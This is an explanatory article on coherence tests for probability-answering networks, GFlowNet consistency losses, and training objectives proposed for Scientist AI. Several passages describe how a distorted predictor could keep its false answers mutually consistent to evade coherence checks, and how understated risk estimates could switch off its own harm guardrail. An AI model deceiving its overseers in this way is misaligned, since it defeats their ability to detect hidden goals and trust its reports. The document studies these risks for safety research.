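# Training an inference network to be self-consistent, and what coherence tests can then show

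## What does it mean for an inference network's answers to be coherent?

An inference network is a neural network that answers questions of the form "how probable is y, given x?" with a number between 0 and 1. It produces that number in a single pass, without the long calculation that an exact answer would need. A set of such answers is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing any of the right answers, which makes the tests attractive for the harder task of finding out whether a capable predictor is honest. But some training methods now penalize incoherence directly, which changes what a good test result means.

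### Why a network answers in place of a calculation

An inference network approximates a posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow, by Bayes' rule, from a dataset and a prior (how plausible each hypothesis was before the data came in). For most questions, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a system called Scientist AI, explains the difficulty with the example of wet grass. Given a model of the weather, it is easy to work out the probability that the grass is wet if it rains, but much harder to work out the probability that it rained if the grass is wet, because wet grass has other causes. An exact calculation has to sum over snow, sleet and their combinations, and also over facts the question doesn't mention, such as whether someone turned on the sprinkler. Each unmentioned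 yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so thirty of them make about a billion. The causal model is also uncertain, so the posterior averages over all the candidate models.

Older methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, handle this by sampling scenarios afresh for each question. They can be slow, and they can miss whole groups of explanations. An inference network moves the computation into training, which happens once, so that it can answer each later question quickly. This is called amortized inference, and its answers are approximate. Some training objectives have the exact posterior as their minimum, a fact Bengio and colleagues emphasize, but a real network trained with finite compute stops short of that minimum, and its remaining errors need not be consistent with one another.

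*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later and more formal account of Scientist AI, defines its predictor as a function that assigns a number to each pair (x, y) on a list of allowed queries. The function is stateless, meaning its output depends only on the current query. If a user asks for the probability of rain and then for the probability of no rain, the second computation has no access to the first result. Both use the same weights, so the two numbers will usually be related, but nothing in the architecture makes them add up to one.

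Two yes-or-no statements A and B can turn out in four ways, and three numbers are enough to specify a probability distribution over four outcomes. An inference network has eight separate outputs for these statements, giving the probabilities of A, not A, B, not B, "A and B", A given B, B given A and B given not A, so its outputs can be inconsistent with one another. A designer could avoid this by having the network output the whole distribution, but that takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers for n statements, which is intractable for large n and is the reason for using an inference network in the first place. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice their predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

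### One distribution behind all the answers

A set of answers is coherent if a single joint distribution yields all of them. A joint distribution assigns a non-negative weight to each complete way the statements could turn out, and the weights add up to one. Four laws of probability follow from this definition, and most of the tests people run are based on them. In what follows, Q(y | x) is the network's answer to "how probable is y, given x?", and Q(y) is its answer when there is no condition.

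- Complement: Q(not y) = 1 − Q(y).
- Product rule: Q(y and z) = Q(y) × Q(z | y).
- Bayes' rule: Q(y | z) = Q(z | y) × Q(y) / Q(z).
- Total probability: Q(z) = Q(z | y) × Q(y) + Q(z | not y) × Q(not y).

The laws of probability overlap; Bayes' rule, for instance, follows from writing the product rule in both orders. They are still worth separating because each relates the answers to a different group of questions. A coherence test asks the network one such group of questions and compares the two sides of the law's equation. The size of the difference is the residual. A residual of zero means that these particular answers satisfy that law.

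In the grass example, suppose a network gives a probability of 0.30 for rain, 0.90 for wet grass given rain, 0.20 for wet grass given no rain and, when asked directly, 0.50 for wet grass. Each number looks reasonable alone. But by the law of total probability, the probability of wet grass should be 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.41, so the residual is 0.09. If the network also gives 0.60 for rain given wet grass, its answers violate Bayes' rule too, because 0.90 × 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.54. We can't tell from either residual which answer is wrong. For example, lowering the 0.50 to 0.41 would satisfy total probability, but so would raising the 0.20 to about 0.33.

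A network can pass many small tests and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three statements A, B and C a probability of 0.5, and gives probability 1 to "exactly one of A and B is true", and the same for B and C and for A and C. Its answers will pass any test that involves only two of the three statements. Yet no probability distribution fits all the answers, because at least two of the three statements must have the same truth value. A finite batch of tests can therefore prove incoherence but cannot establish coherence over every question the network might receive.

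### The betting reading

Coherence can also be described in terms of betting, an idea that goes back to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Each stated probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. De Finetti proved that the prices are coherent exactly when no combination of purchases and sales guarantees the bettor a profit. A combination that does guarantee one is called a Dutch book.

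*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the theorem to measure incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about the next day's return on a stock, one question per session, so that no answer could draw on another, as is also true of a stateless inference network. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A bettor with a total stake of one unit can exploit this by buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return lands in the wide range, the payout from one of the narrow tickets covers what the bettor owes. If it lands outside, no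 ticket pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, about 0.011.

The betting interpretation also works for conditional answers, provided that the seller refunds a ticket on "wet, given rain" whenever it does not rain. In the grass example, the bettor sells a ticket on wet grass for 0.50, then buys one on "wet, given rain" for 0.90 and one on "wet, given no rain" for 0.20. The payouts for wet grass cancel, leaving a loss of 0.40 if it rains and a gain of 0.30 if it does not. If the bettor also buys seven-tenths of a ticket on rain, at a price of 0.30 for a whole ticket, the gain is 0.09 in both cases, which equals the residual of the total probability test.

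This is useful even if no one bets. Andrews and Sarkar score a whole set of answers by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. They show that this score equals the smallest limit on how far each answer may move that still lets the set become coherent. The score covers all the relations among the chosen questions, whereas a single law covers only one. It still depends on which questions are chosen, and adding questions can raise it but never lower it.

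### Coherent answers can all be wrong

Neither reading refers to the world. We can compare two networks with an assumed posterior for the grass questions, given in the second column of the table.

| Question | Posterior | Incoherent network | Coherent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Wet, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Wet, given no rain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wet | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
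| Rain, given wet | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The coherent network passes every test on these questions, up to rounding, but all five of its answers are wrong, by between 0.10 and 0.40. The incoherent network fails two tests but predicts the weather much more accurately. In a more extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Nothing in the definition of coherence connects it to accuracy, so how often the two go together in actual models is an empirical question.

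### Why test a predictor for coherence at all?

One reason to test whether a model's answers are coherent is that there may be nothing else to test. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) consider models whose answers people cannot check, such as a chess engine that plays far better than any human or a forecaster of events that have yet to happen. Even when no one knows the true answers to two questions, people may know how those answers must relate. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. This proves an error without any ground truth, but passing the check does not prove that the answers are correct.

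Getting from errors to hidden goals takes a further argument, which is that a distortion is hard to keep consistent. Suppose an engineer asks how probable it is that a proposed valve change will injure someone, and the network answers 0.01 when the posterior is 0.20. The engineer then asks for the probability of a leak, of an injury given a leak, and of an injury without one. If the network answers 0.25, 0.80 and zero, total probability gives 0.20, which contradicts the earlier answer of 0.01. To pass the test, the network would have to distort a second answer, for example by putting the probability of a leak at 0.0125. But that probability is itself linked to corrosion, pressure readings and the record of similar plants, and data may settle some of those. The distortion either spreads until it reaches an answer that can be checked, or leaves a residual inconsistency where it stops. The argument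 applies to any distorted predictor, meaning a network whose answers depart systematically from the posterior, whether or not the distortion serves a goal.

This argument is decent but has two weak points. First, every finite inference network has some residuals, so a failed test is poor evidence of a goal in particular. Second, the spreading distortion has to conflict with something fixed before a test can detect it. If a network adjusted its answers about the leak, the corrosion and everything else upstream to match, it would coherently describe a slightly safer plant, and no coherence test would find the difference unless reliable data bore on it. *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey of the subject, makes this objection in general terms, granting that rigorous consistency checks could make deception harder but adding that deceptions can often be consistent.

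### Scientist AI and the problem of the trained test

The argument matters most for Scientist AI, which LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing with Yoshua Bengio. The aim is a highly capable system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A second trained part, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain a question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those too. The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of some specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In another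 LawZero example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55% probability that they would, but it also gives a 30% probability that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it.

So a Predictor that understated the right risks would switch off the check on itself, on questions for which outcome data hardly exist. LawZero's main defence is that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Coherence is a further obstacle. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that need very large errors or many coordinated ones. The typical case is a long series of false reassurances across many queries or users, each consistent with the others and with any cover story. They expect that staying coherent while steering towards such a harm would conflict with constraints on paraphrase, entailment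 and contradiction. They argue for this informally, and their safety theorem does not prove it.

Those constraints, however, are part of the training objective. Bengio and colleagues describe a process that improves the Predictor by removing inconsistencies, and the losses of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), an older family of methods from some of the same researchers, also penalize a network for probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Training of this kind should make an honest predictor more coherent. It could also make a distorted one more coherent, by removing the residuals that would have revealed the distortion without removing the distortion itself. *AI Deception* describes the same risk, that training against consistency checks could inadvertently produce a "more competent and consistent liar". A distorted predictor would have had trouble passing a coherence test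 before such training, but it is less clear what a pass shows once the test has become the training target.

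## How do GFlowNet losses train for consistency?

A GFlowNet learns to build objects step by step so that it produces each finished object with probability proportional to a given reward. It makes several kinds of estimate about this process, which have to agree with each other. Its training losses are the squared residuals of the equations that express this agreement. GFlowNets are thus a case of using a coherence test as a training target. They are well studied, and on a small enough example we can work out by hand what a low loss guarantees.

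### States, policies and flows

Suppose the network assembles molecules from building blocks. Each partly built molecule is a state, and adding a block leads to the next state. Every run starts from the same empty state, s₀, and ends at a finished molecule x with a reward R(x), such as an estimate of how strongly the molecule binds to a protein. Chemists usually want varied, good candidates, so the network should produce each x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible molecules. There are billions of possible molecules, too many to compute Z by listing them.

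Bayesian inference has the same form. If the reward is a prior multiplied by a likelihood (how well a hypothesis fits the data), then sampling in proportion to the reward means sampling from the posterior, as *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) points out. Training a GFlowNet on such a reward is therefore a form of amortized inference, where Z is the intractable sum.

A GFlowNet can learn three things:

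- The forward policy P(s′ | s) is the probability of stepping from state s to state s′.
- The backward policy B(s | s′) is the probability that a run now at s′ arrived there from s.
- The flow F(s) is the amount of unnormalized probability that passes through s. If Z units of water enter at s₀ and divide at every state according to the forward policy, F(s) is the amount that reaches s.

In a small example graph, the network can step from s₀ to a or b. From a it can finish at x₁ or x₂, and from b at x₂ or x₃. The rewards of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 1, so their sum Z is 4 and the correct probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

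Two of the four complete paths end at x₂, so the backward policy divides the reward of x₂ between them. Without this division, making each path's probability proportional to the reward at its end would count the reward of x₂ twice, and x₂ would come up two-thirds of the time. We divide the reward evenly, setting B(a | x₂) = B(b | x₂) = 1/2. Each path then carries one unit of flow, so F(a) = F(b) = 2 and every choice in the graph is fifty-fifty.

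### Four versions of the balance condition

The oldest GFlowNet loss, flow matching, is based on an analogy with water flowing through pipes. It requires the flow into each intermediate state to equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished object to equal that object's reward. Checking one state requires adding up the flows between it and all its neighbouring states.

Detailed balance avoids the sums by checking one step at a time:

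F(s) × P(s′ | s) = F(s′) × B(s | s′), with F(x) = R(x) for finished objects.

Dividing both sides by Z turns this equation into the product rule, written in both orders. F(s)/Z is the probability that a run passes through s, so the left side becomes the probability of passing through s and then stepping to s′, and the right side becomes the probability of passing through s′ and having come from s.

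Trajectory balance, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced, checks a complete path τ from s₀ to an object x:

Z × P(τ) = R(x) × B(τ | x).

Here P(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the path, and B(τ | x) is the product of the backward probabilities. The network needs only a single estimate of Z instead of a flow estimate for each intermediate state.

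Sub-trajectory balance applies to any unbroken stretch of a path, from a state s to a later state t:

F(s) × P(stretch) = F(t) × B(stretch), again with F(x) = R(x) for finished objects.

A stretch of one step gives detailed balance, and a stretch that covers the whole path gives trajectory balance.

For each of the four conditions, the residual is the logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side, and the loss is the residual squared. Because the residual uses a ratio instead of a difference, a factor-of-two error produces the same loss whether the flow is 2 or 2 million. This matters because flows can differ by many orders of magnitude between the start of a path and its end.

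The losses have the same optimum but differ in how quickly training reaches it. With detailed balance, the reward directly corrects only the last step of a path, and earlier steps improve only as that correction spreads back through the flow estimates. Trajectory balance corrects every step at once, but its training signal is noisier because everything that happens later in the path affects the correction to an early step. As a compromise, *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022) averages the loss over all n(n + 1)/2 stretches of an n-step path, weighting each by λ raised to the power of its length. The loss becomes detailed balance as λ approaches zero, where only single steps count, and trajectory balance as λ grows without limit, where only the full path counts. In the paper's experiments, networks trained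 with intermediate values of λ reached the target distribution in fewer training steps and coped better with long paths and sparse rewards.

### Why zero loss on every path gives the right sampler

The proof assumes that trajectory balance holds exactly on every complete path, and adds up the equations for all the paths that end at one object x. The left sides add up to Z times the probability that the network produces x. The right sides add up to R(x) times the sum of those paths' backward probabilities. That sum is 1, because a walk from x under the backward policy must reach s₀ along one of these paths. So Z times the probability of x equals R(x) for every x. Adding this up over all objects shows that the network's Z is the true sum of the rewards.

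Detailed balance leads to the same result because it implies trajectory balance. When we multiply the detailed balance equations for the steps of a path, each intermediate flow appears once on each side and cancels, leaving the trajectory balance equation.

*GFlowNet Foundations* describes this as a principle of local coherence, meaning that if all the learned parts agree with their neighbours, the whole system estimates the right global quantities. The proof requires that the equations contain the true rewards and hold on every path. A network can violate either condition and still look well balanced.

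### A wrong network with balanced first steps

Now change the small graph so that F(a) = 3 and F(b) = 1. Z stays at 4, the network steps to a with probability 3/4, and its choices at a and b remain even. Detailed balance gives one equation for each of the six steps:

| Step | Left side | Right side | Squared log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to a | 4 × 3/4 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| s₀ to b | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
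| a to x₁ | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.16 |
| a to x₂ | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 0.16 |
| b to x₂ | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 0.48 |
| b to x₃ | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.48 |

The first two steps balance exactly, as they do in the correct network. But this network produces x₁ with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 instead of 1/4, and x₃ with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4. Only the steps into finished objects, where the rewards enter, reveal the error. Flow matching would reveal even less, showing errors only at x₁ and x₃, because the flows into x₂ (1.5 and 0.5) add up to its correct reward of 2.

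### Consistency terms and the anchor

In the example, the equations for the first steps compare the network's outputs only with one another, so they are pure consistency terms. The equations for the last steps also contain the anchor, R(x), a number that comes from outside the network. Trajectory balance combines consistency and the anchor in a single equation, since every complete path ends at a reward.

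Without the anchor, consistency terms put no limit on what the network samples. If the network can choose its own flows at the finished objects and learn the backward policy at x₂, it can set the flows at x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 1.5, 2 and 0.5, and the backward probability of a at x₂ to 3/4. All six equations then hold exactly, but the network samples objects in proportion to the flows it chose instead of the rewards it was given. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues prove more generally that any choice of flows at the finished objects, together with any backward policy, determines exactly one consistent set of flows for the rest of the graph. So for every wrong distribution over the objects, there is a network that satisfies all the consistency equations and samples from that distribution.

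da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, connect this to networks that answer probability questions directly. They study generative marginalization models, which can give the probability of any partial description of an object in a single pass. Such a model has to meet two conditions. Under the correctness condition, the probability of each complete object must match its reward divided by Z. Under the consistency condition, the probabilities of partial descriptions must obey the product rule each time a detail is added. The three researchers prove that the penalty for breaking this rule is a weighted form of the detailed-balance loss, for a GFlowNet that fills in the details in random order. They also show that the anchor can take different forms. The original models used a separate training term that pulls the probabilities of complete objects towards the rewards, whereas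 *Particle GFlowNets* simply fixes the flow at each complete object to equal its reward and trains on consistency alone.

Two popular GFlowNet variants, forward-looking GFlowNets and learned energy decompositions, add a term to every step so that partly built objects receive some credit before the end. To sample correctly, they still need the remaining flow at each finished object to have a fixed value. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) prove that if training leaves that flow free, the network can reach zero loss on every step and still sample x in proportion to R(x) multiplied by whatever leftover flow it learned at x. They have "significant reasons to believe" that some of the original experiments with both variants ran this way, perhaps by accident. An anchor must leave only one distribution that satisfies the consistency equations,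 and it is easy to write one that leaves many, even when the reward appears at every step.

### The loss applies only where training looks

A correct anchor does not help on paths that training never visits. There are far too many paths to check, so training samples some, usually from the network's own forward policy with a little extra randomness, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss on those. Whitammer and colleagues state that the proof applies if the training policy gives every path a positive probability and the average loss reaches its minimum. With finite training, giving every path a positive probability may not be enough.

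On the same small graph with the true rewards, a network could step to a with probability 0.999, make even choices after that, and estimate Z at about 2.002. Both paths through a would then balance exactly, rewards included, because 2.002 × 0.999 × 1/2 = 1. The two paths through b would be wrong by a factor of about 1,000, but the network would hardly ever take them. The next table compares this collapsed network with the earlier shifted network, in which F(a) was 3. Total variation distance, in the last row, is half the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities.

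| | Shifted network | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of x₁ (correct: 0.25) | 0.375 | 0.4995 |
| Probability of x₂ (correct: 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of x₃ (correct: 0.25) | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
| Average trajectory-balance loss on the network's own paths | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Average loss with all four paths weighted equally | 0.32 | 24 |
| Total variation distance from the target | 0.125 | 0.25 |

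The collapsed network's loss on its own paths is about five times lower, but its samples are twice as bad. On a graph this small, training would correct this, because the rare visits to b produce very large losses. In a realistic space, the network might enter the region corresponding to b only once in a billion runs. A trained network may generalize to paths it has not visited, and in large spaces it has to, but the loss does not enforce this.

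Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, observed such a collapse in an experiment whose target had two separate ring-shaped regions of high reward. They trained a GFlowNet in the usual way, mixing its forward policy with a small share of uniformly random steps. Although these steps can in theory reach everything, the network put most of its probability on one ring and under-represented the more distant one. Random steps help little when high rewards are rare. For example, 32 random binary choices produce a particular string about once in 4 billion attempts.

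Dall'Antonia and colleagues' remedy is to train a second GFlowNet solely for exploration. Multiplying the main network's Z by its probability of producing an object x gives an estimate of the reward that the network implicitly assigns to x. If this implied reward is below a set fraction or multiple of the true reward, x counts as under-sampled. The second network learns to sample only the under-sampled objects, in proportion to their reward, and the main network trains on paths from both networks. The researchers prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same region and balance there, the exploration loss still pushes the second network out. An ordinary balance loss would not, because it is already zero on the visited paths. In a search for short antimicrobial peptides among about 10¹³ candidates, the method found roughly ten times as many promising sequences as earlier exploration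 methods did.

### What the loss can guarantee, and how fast

For years the theory covered only the case of zero loss everywhere. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied how wrong a network can be when its loss is small but not zero. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that the trajectory-balance loss is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learned distribution and the target. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are equal. Such a bound must depend on where the training paths come from. For example, the collapsed network has a loss of 0.05 on its own paths but a KL divergence of 0.34 in one direction and 1.38 in the other.

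Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, make this dependence explicit. For trajectory balance, their theorem reads:

KL divergence, summed over both directions ≤ c × √(coverage factor × average squared log ratio).

The number c is at most 2 and measures how much the network's distribution over paths differs from the correct one. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of that difference to its share of the training samples. It is large when the errors are on paths that training rarely samples. If each network trains on its own paths, the factor is 2 for the shifted network and 500 for the collapsed one. The theorem then limits their errors to 0.35 and 4.9, and the actual errors are 0.14 and 1.7. Ranking the two networks by the bound therefore gives the correct order, while ranking them by the loss alone reverses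 it. If training never samples some path on which the network is wrong, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the coverage factor for a real network, because doing so requires the correct distribution. Their result explains when to trust a low loss, but a developer can't use it to certify a particular model. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) concludes that poor coverage also increases the number of sampled paths needed for an estimate of a given accuracy, in proportion to the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the target.

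Hu and colleagues also analyse the speed of training. With good coverage and some technical conditions, the average loss after T training steps falls in proportion to 1/T, and the KL divergence in proportion to 1/√T, until both reach a floor. The floor reflects imbalances that no small change to the network's weights would reduce, so they don't contribute to the training gradient. It is zero for a network that stores a separate number for every state or step, but may not be for a real neural network. The training paths usually come from the network itself, so each update also changes the paths used for the next one. The same rates hold if this drift is slow enough, and mixing in exploration or replaying old paths helps to slow it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that all these conditions still need checking for neural networks in practice.

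The choice of loss also affects which regions a network finds. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, replace the square of the log ratio with other functions of it. All of these losses have the same minimum if the training paths cover everything the target covers, but they penalize errors by different amounts. For the two neglected paths in the collapsed network, where the log ratio is −6.9, the standard loss (which they define with a factor of one half) is about 24. The loss based on the forward KL divergence is about 990 and the one based on the Pearson divergence is about 6, so the effect of a single visit to a neglected region depends heavily on the loss.

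Their experiment on a grid with four high-reward corners fits this arithmetic. Samplers trained with the forward-KL loss, or with a related loss based on the Hellinger distance, found all four corners faster than those trained with standard trajectory balance. Samplers trained with the Pearson loss got stuck at the first corner they reached. In molecule design, a loss slightly on the forward-KL side of the standard one gave more diverse molecules, while one slightly on the Pearson side led to collapse. A better loss can make good use of a rare visit to a path, but none of these losses can act on a path that training never samples.

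### A correctness measure that differs from the loss

There are other reasons not to read accuracy off the residuals. One is that the same error does more damage in some places than in others. da Silva, Alves and colleagues start from a balanced network, add an extra amount of flow δ at one state, and send it all to one of the next states. The damage depends on how much of the target distribution lies downstream. When the extra flow starts at s₀, the total variation distance lies between two limits:

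- The lower limit is δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − the target probability of all objects that the extra flow can reach).
- The upper limit is δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − the smallest target probability among those objects).

In the small graph, adding 4 units of flow through a gives the same probabilities as the shifted network, because F(a) becomes 6 while F(b) is 2. The limits on the distance are then 1/8 and 3/8. The actual distance is 1/8 if the extra flow divides evenly between x₁ and x₂, and would be 3/8 if all of it went to x₁. On a regular tree of states with equal rewards, an error can do the most damage near the root, because more objects lie below it. The ordinary detailed-balance loss doesn't account for this difference because it weights every step equally.

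Some residuals are also impossible to remove. When the states are graphs, such as molecules, the policy is often a graph neural network, and these networks cannot distinguish certain pairs of steps. In one test, da Silva, Alves and colleagues gave such a network two possible next steps with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. It assigned both the same probability throughout training, so the error stayed at 0.4. A persistent residual can therefore come from the architecture rather than the training target.

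Their alternative is a measure called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). Despite the name, it does not compare the network's outputs with one another. It works as follows:

1. Pick a small random set of finished objects.
2. Compute the probability that the network produces each of them. If many paths lead to an object, estimate the probability by sampling paths backward from it.
3. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set, and do the same with the true rewards.
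4. Take the total variation distance between the two, and average it over many such sets.

Rescaling within the set removes the need to know Z. If every possible set of the chosen size can be selected, the average is zero only when the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward. For pairs of objects in the small graph, FCS is 0.16 for the shifted network and 0.33 for the collapsed one, so it ranks them correctly.

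In tasks small enough for an exact comparison, FCS tracked the true total variation distance closely, with rank correlations of 0.99 for generating sets and 0.90 for generating sequences, and was up to a thousand times faster to compute. It also detected the faults in the two variants with unfixed final flows, which provably sample from the wrong distribution. More common measures were misleading. One compares the average reward of the network's samples with the average under the target. It gave the two faulty variants a score of 100%, while the correctly anchored trajectory-balance networks scored between 81% and 97%. Counting the high-reward objects found during training was misleading in the same way.

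Unlike the training loss, FCS depends only on what the network finally produces, not on its internal flow estimates, and the evaluator can choose the objects without regard to the paths used in training. The second advantage is easy to lose. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues' own implementation takes the objects from batches of paths sampled by a fixed policy, so FCS also misses any region that the policy misses. FCS also requires the true reward of every chosen object. A scoring program can provide this for a molecule, but it is unavailable for forecasts that nobody can check, the cases where coherence tests seemed most useful.

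If there is no such outside measure, small balance residuals on paths sampled as in training show only that training converged, not that the network is consistent, because the training loss is computed from the same residuals. The developer already knows that training converged, since the running value of the loss decides when to stop in the training procedure that Whitammer and colleagues describe. The collapsed network would do very well on such a check, because in a sample of 100 of its own paths, there is a 90% chance that every one balances exactly.

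## What consistency terms have been proposed for Scientist AI?

A GFlowNet that designs molecules can compare each finished molecule with a computed reward, but Scientist AI's Predictor has to answer open-ended questions in plain language, and for most of them no program can compute the right number. Its designers have published a list of conditions that a training objective must meet, but not a finished loss. They draw on a general theory of how to measure and remove inconsistency. Under their conditions, consistency terms cannot be the whole objective.

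### From a training method to a list of requirements

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI as two trained components. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data. Each theory's weight is its posterior probability, based on a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description. An inference machine answers questions by approximating the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If two theories have equal weight and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the inference machine should put the probability of harm at about one half. An ordinarily trained network might settle on either theory and be overconfident.

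The Scientist AI proposal suggested GFlowNet objectives as one way to train both the world model and the inference machine. The world model would learn to construct theories, with each theory's prior and likelihood anchoring the training objective. The inference machine could learn largely from synthetic examples generated by the world model, much as AlphaGo learned from games generated from the rules of Go. At the time, researchers had tried these methods only on specialized theories that were short enough for a network far smaller than today's leading models to write out.

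The 2026 paper keeps the posterior as the target and replaces the training recipe with requirements. The Predictor serves as the inference machine. The Explainer is the closest counterpart to the old theory generator, but it proposes individual statements instead of whole theories.

Before training, software also rewrites each source as a record of what is actually known. A direct measurement, a proof or the output of a computation counts as a fact. Anything else becomes a record that somebody said something, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim. Whether the claim is true is then a latent variable, meaning one that no record establishes, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. The data therefore directly establish only a small set of facts and a very large set of utterances. Consistency matters so much in this design because answers to most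 questions of interest are tied to the data only through their relations to other answers.

### What the objective must do

Bengio and colleagues call the training objective J. It gives each possible Predictor Q a score of zero or more. With Pₙ as the posterior after n records, J must satisfy:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

This rules out an objective made only of consistency terms, because it would be zero for every coherent set of answers, however wrong. J must therefore also contain anchors, and only the dataset and the prior are available. J cannot measure the distance between Q and Pₙ, because nobody can compute Pₙ for most questions. The paper leaves open how to combine the anchors with consistency terms so that the posterior is the only minimum.

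J must also be an average of per-query losses over queries drawn from some training distribution. That distribution must give a minimum share to safety-relevant queries, meaning queries about how releasing a particular answer would change the probability of a specified harm. The guardrail relies on these queries.

The share matters because errors on rare queries add little to J. Suppose the loss on each query is the KL divergence from the posterior, and safety queries make up 1% of training. A Predictor that answers 0.01 where the posterior gives 0.20 has a loss of 0.43 on that query. If it makes this error on every safety query, J is 0.0043. If it does so on one safety query in a thousand, J is about 0.000004, which a developer could hardly distinguish from ordinary training error. The requirement sets a minimum share for safety queries as a group, not for each query, so it reduces the coverage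 problem familiar from GFlowNets but does not remove it.

The ban on rewarding a Predictor for the consequences of its answers applies to J, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. Bengio and colleagues also state this rule formally. If futures are interchangeable under the prior, as the two outcomes of a fair coin are, swapping them throughout the Predictor's answers must not change the score J gives it. They prove that such swaps leave the posterior unchanged, but acknowledge that the requirement on training is hard to test from a system's outward behaviour.

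They also sketch a structure for J that would satisfy the informal version of the rule. One part of J fits the Predictor's beliefs about the dataset and its causes. Another part fits its predictions about the future to those beliefs, using a "stop-gradient" operation to block corrections in the opposite direction. If the belief that a valve is corroded conflicts with the forecast that nobody will be injured, this second part can change the forecast but not the belief. This is the most specific consistency term in the paper, but it is only an outline, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether it satisfies the formal rule.

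Another consistency condition applies when the system releases an answer. A published forecast can change the event it describes, so the Predictor should still give the released number when it assumes that number has been published. Suppose the Predictor gives a candidate a 0.60 chance of winning, but gives 0.55 on the assumption that 0.60 is published, because the candidate's supporters would become complacent. Then 0.60 fails the condition. Several numbers may pass, or none. If several pass, the surrounding software chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria. No training signal may flow back from the released number to the Predictor.

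### Two routes to the same answer

The Predictor can answer a question directly, in one pass. It can also take a slower route through the Explainer:

1. The Explainer proposes a few latent statements that bear on the question.
2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the software draws truth values at random with those probabilities.
3. The Predictor answers the original question again, taking the drawn truth values as given.
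4. The software repeats this many times and averages the answers.

For a question about y given x and a single latent statement z, the average approaches

Q(z | x) × Q(y | z, x) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | not z, x).

This is one side of the law of total probability, with x added to every condition, and the direct answer, Q(y | x), is the other. If the Predictor is coherent, the two sides agree for any statement the Explainer proposes, and any gap beyond sampling error is a residual. In the earlier valve example, the direct answer is 0.01 and the answer through "there is a leak" is 0.20, so the residual is 0.19. With 100 random draws, the average has a standard error of about 0.035, so a gap of 0.19 would stand out but a gap of 0.03 would not.

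Bengio and colleagues use the symbol Q(y | x) for both answers and do not define a loss term for the gap, but they do explain how latent statements should help during training. When a record says that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. For an article reporting that a compound is toxic, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the compound is toxic, and how probable the article would be in either case. If its estimate of toxicity is wrong, it should predict the contents of other articles and measurements less well. Training on that data can therefore correct the estimate, even if no record settles whether the compound is toxic.

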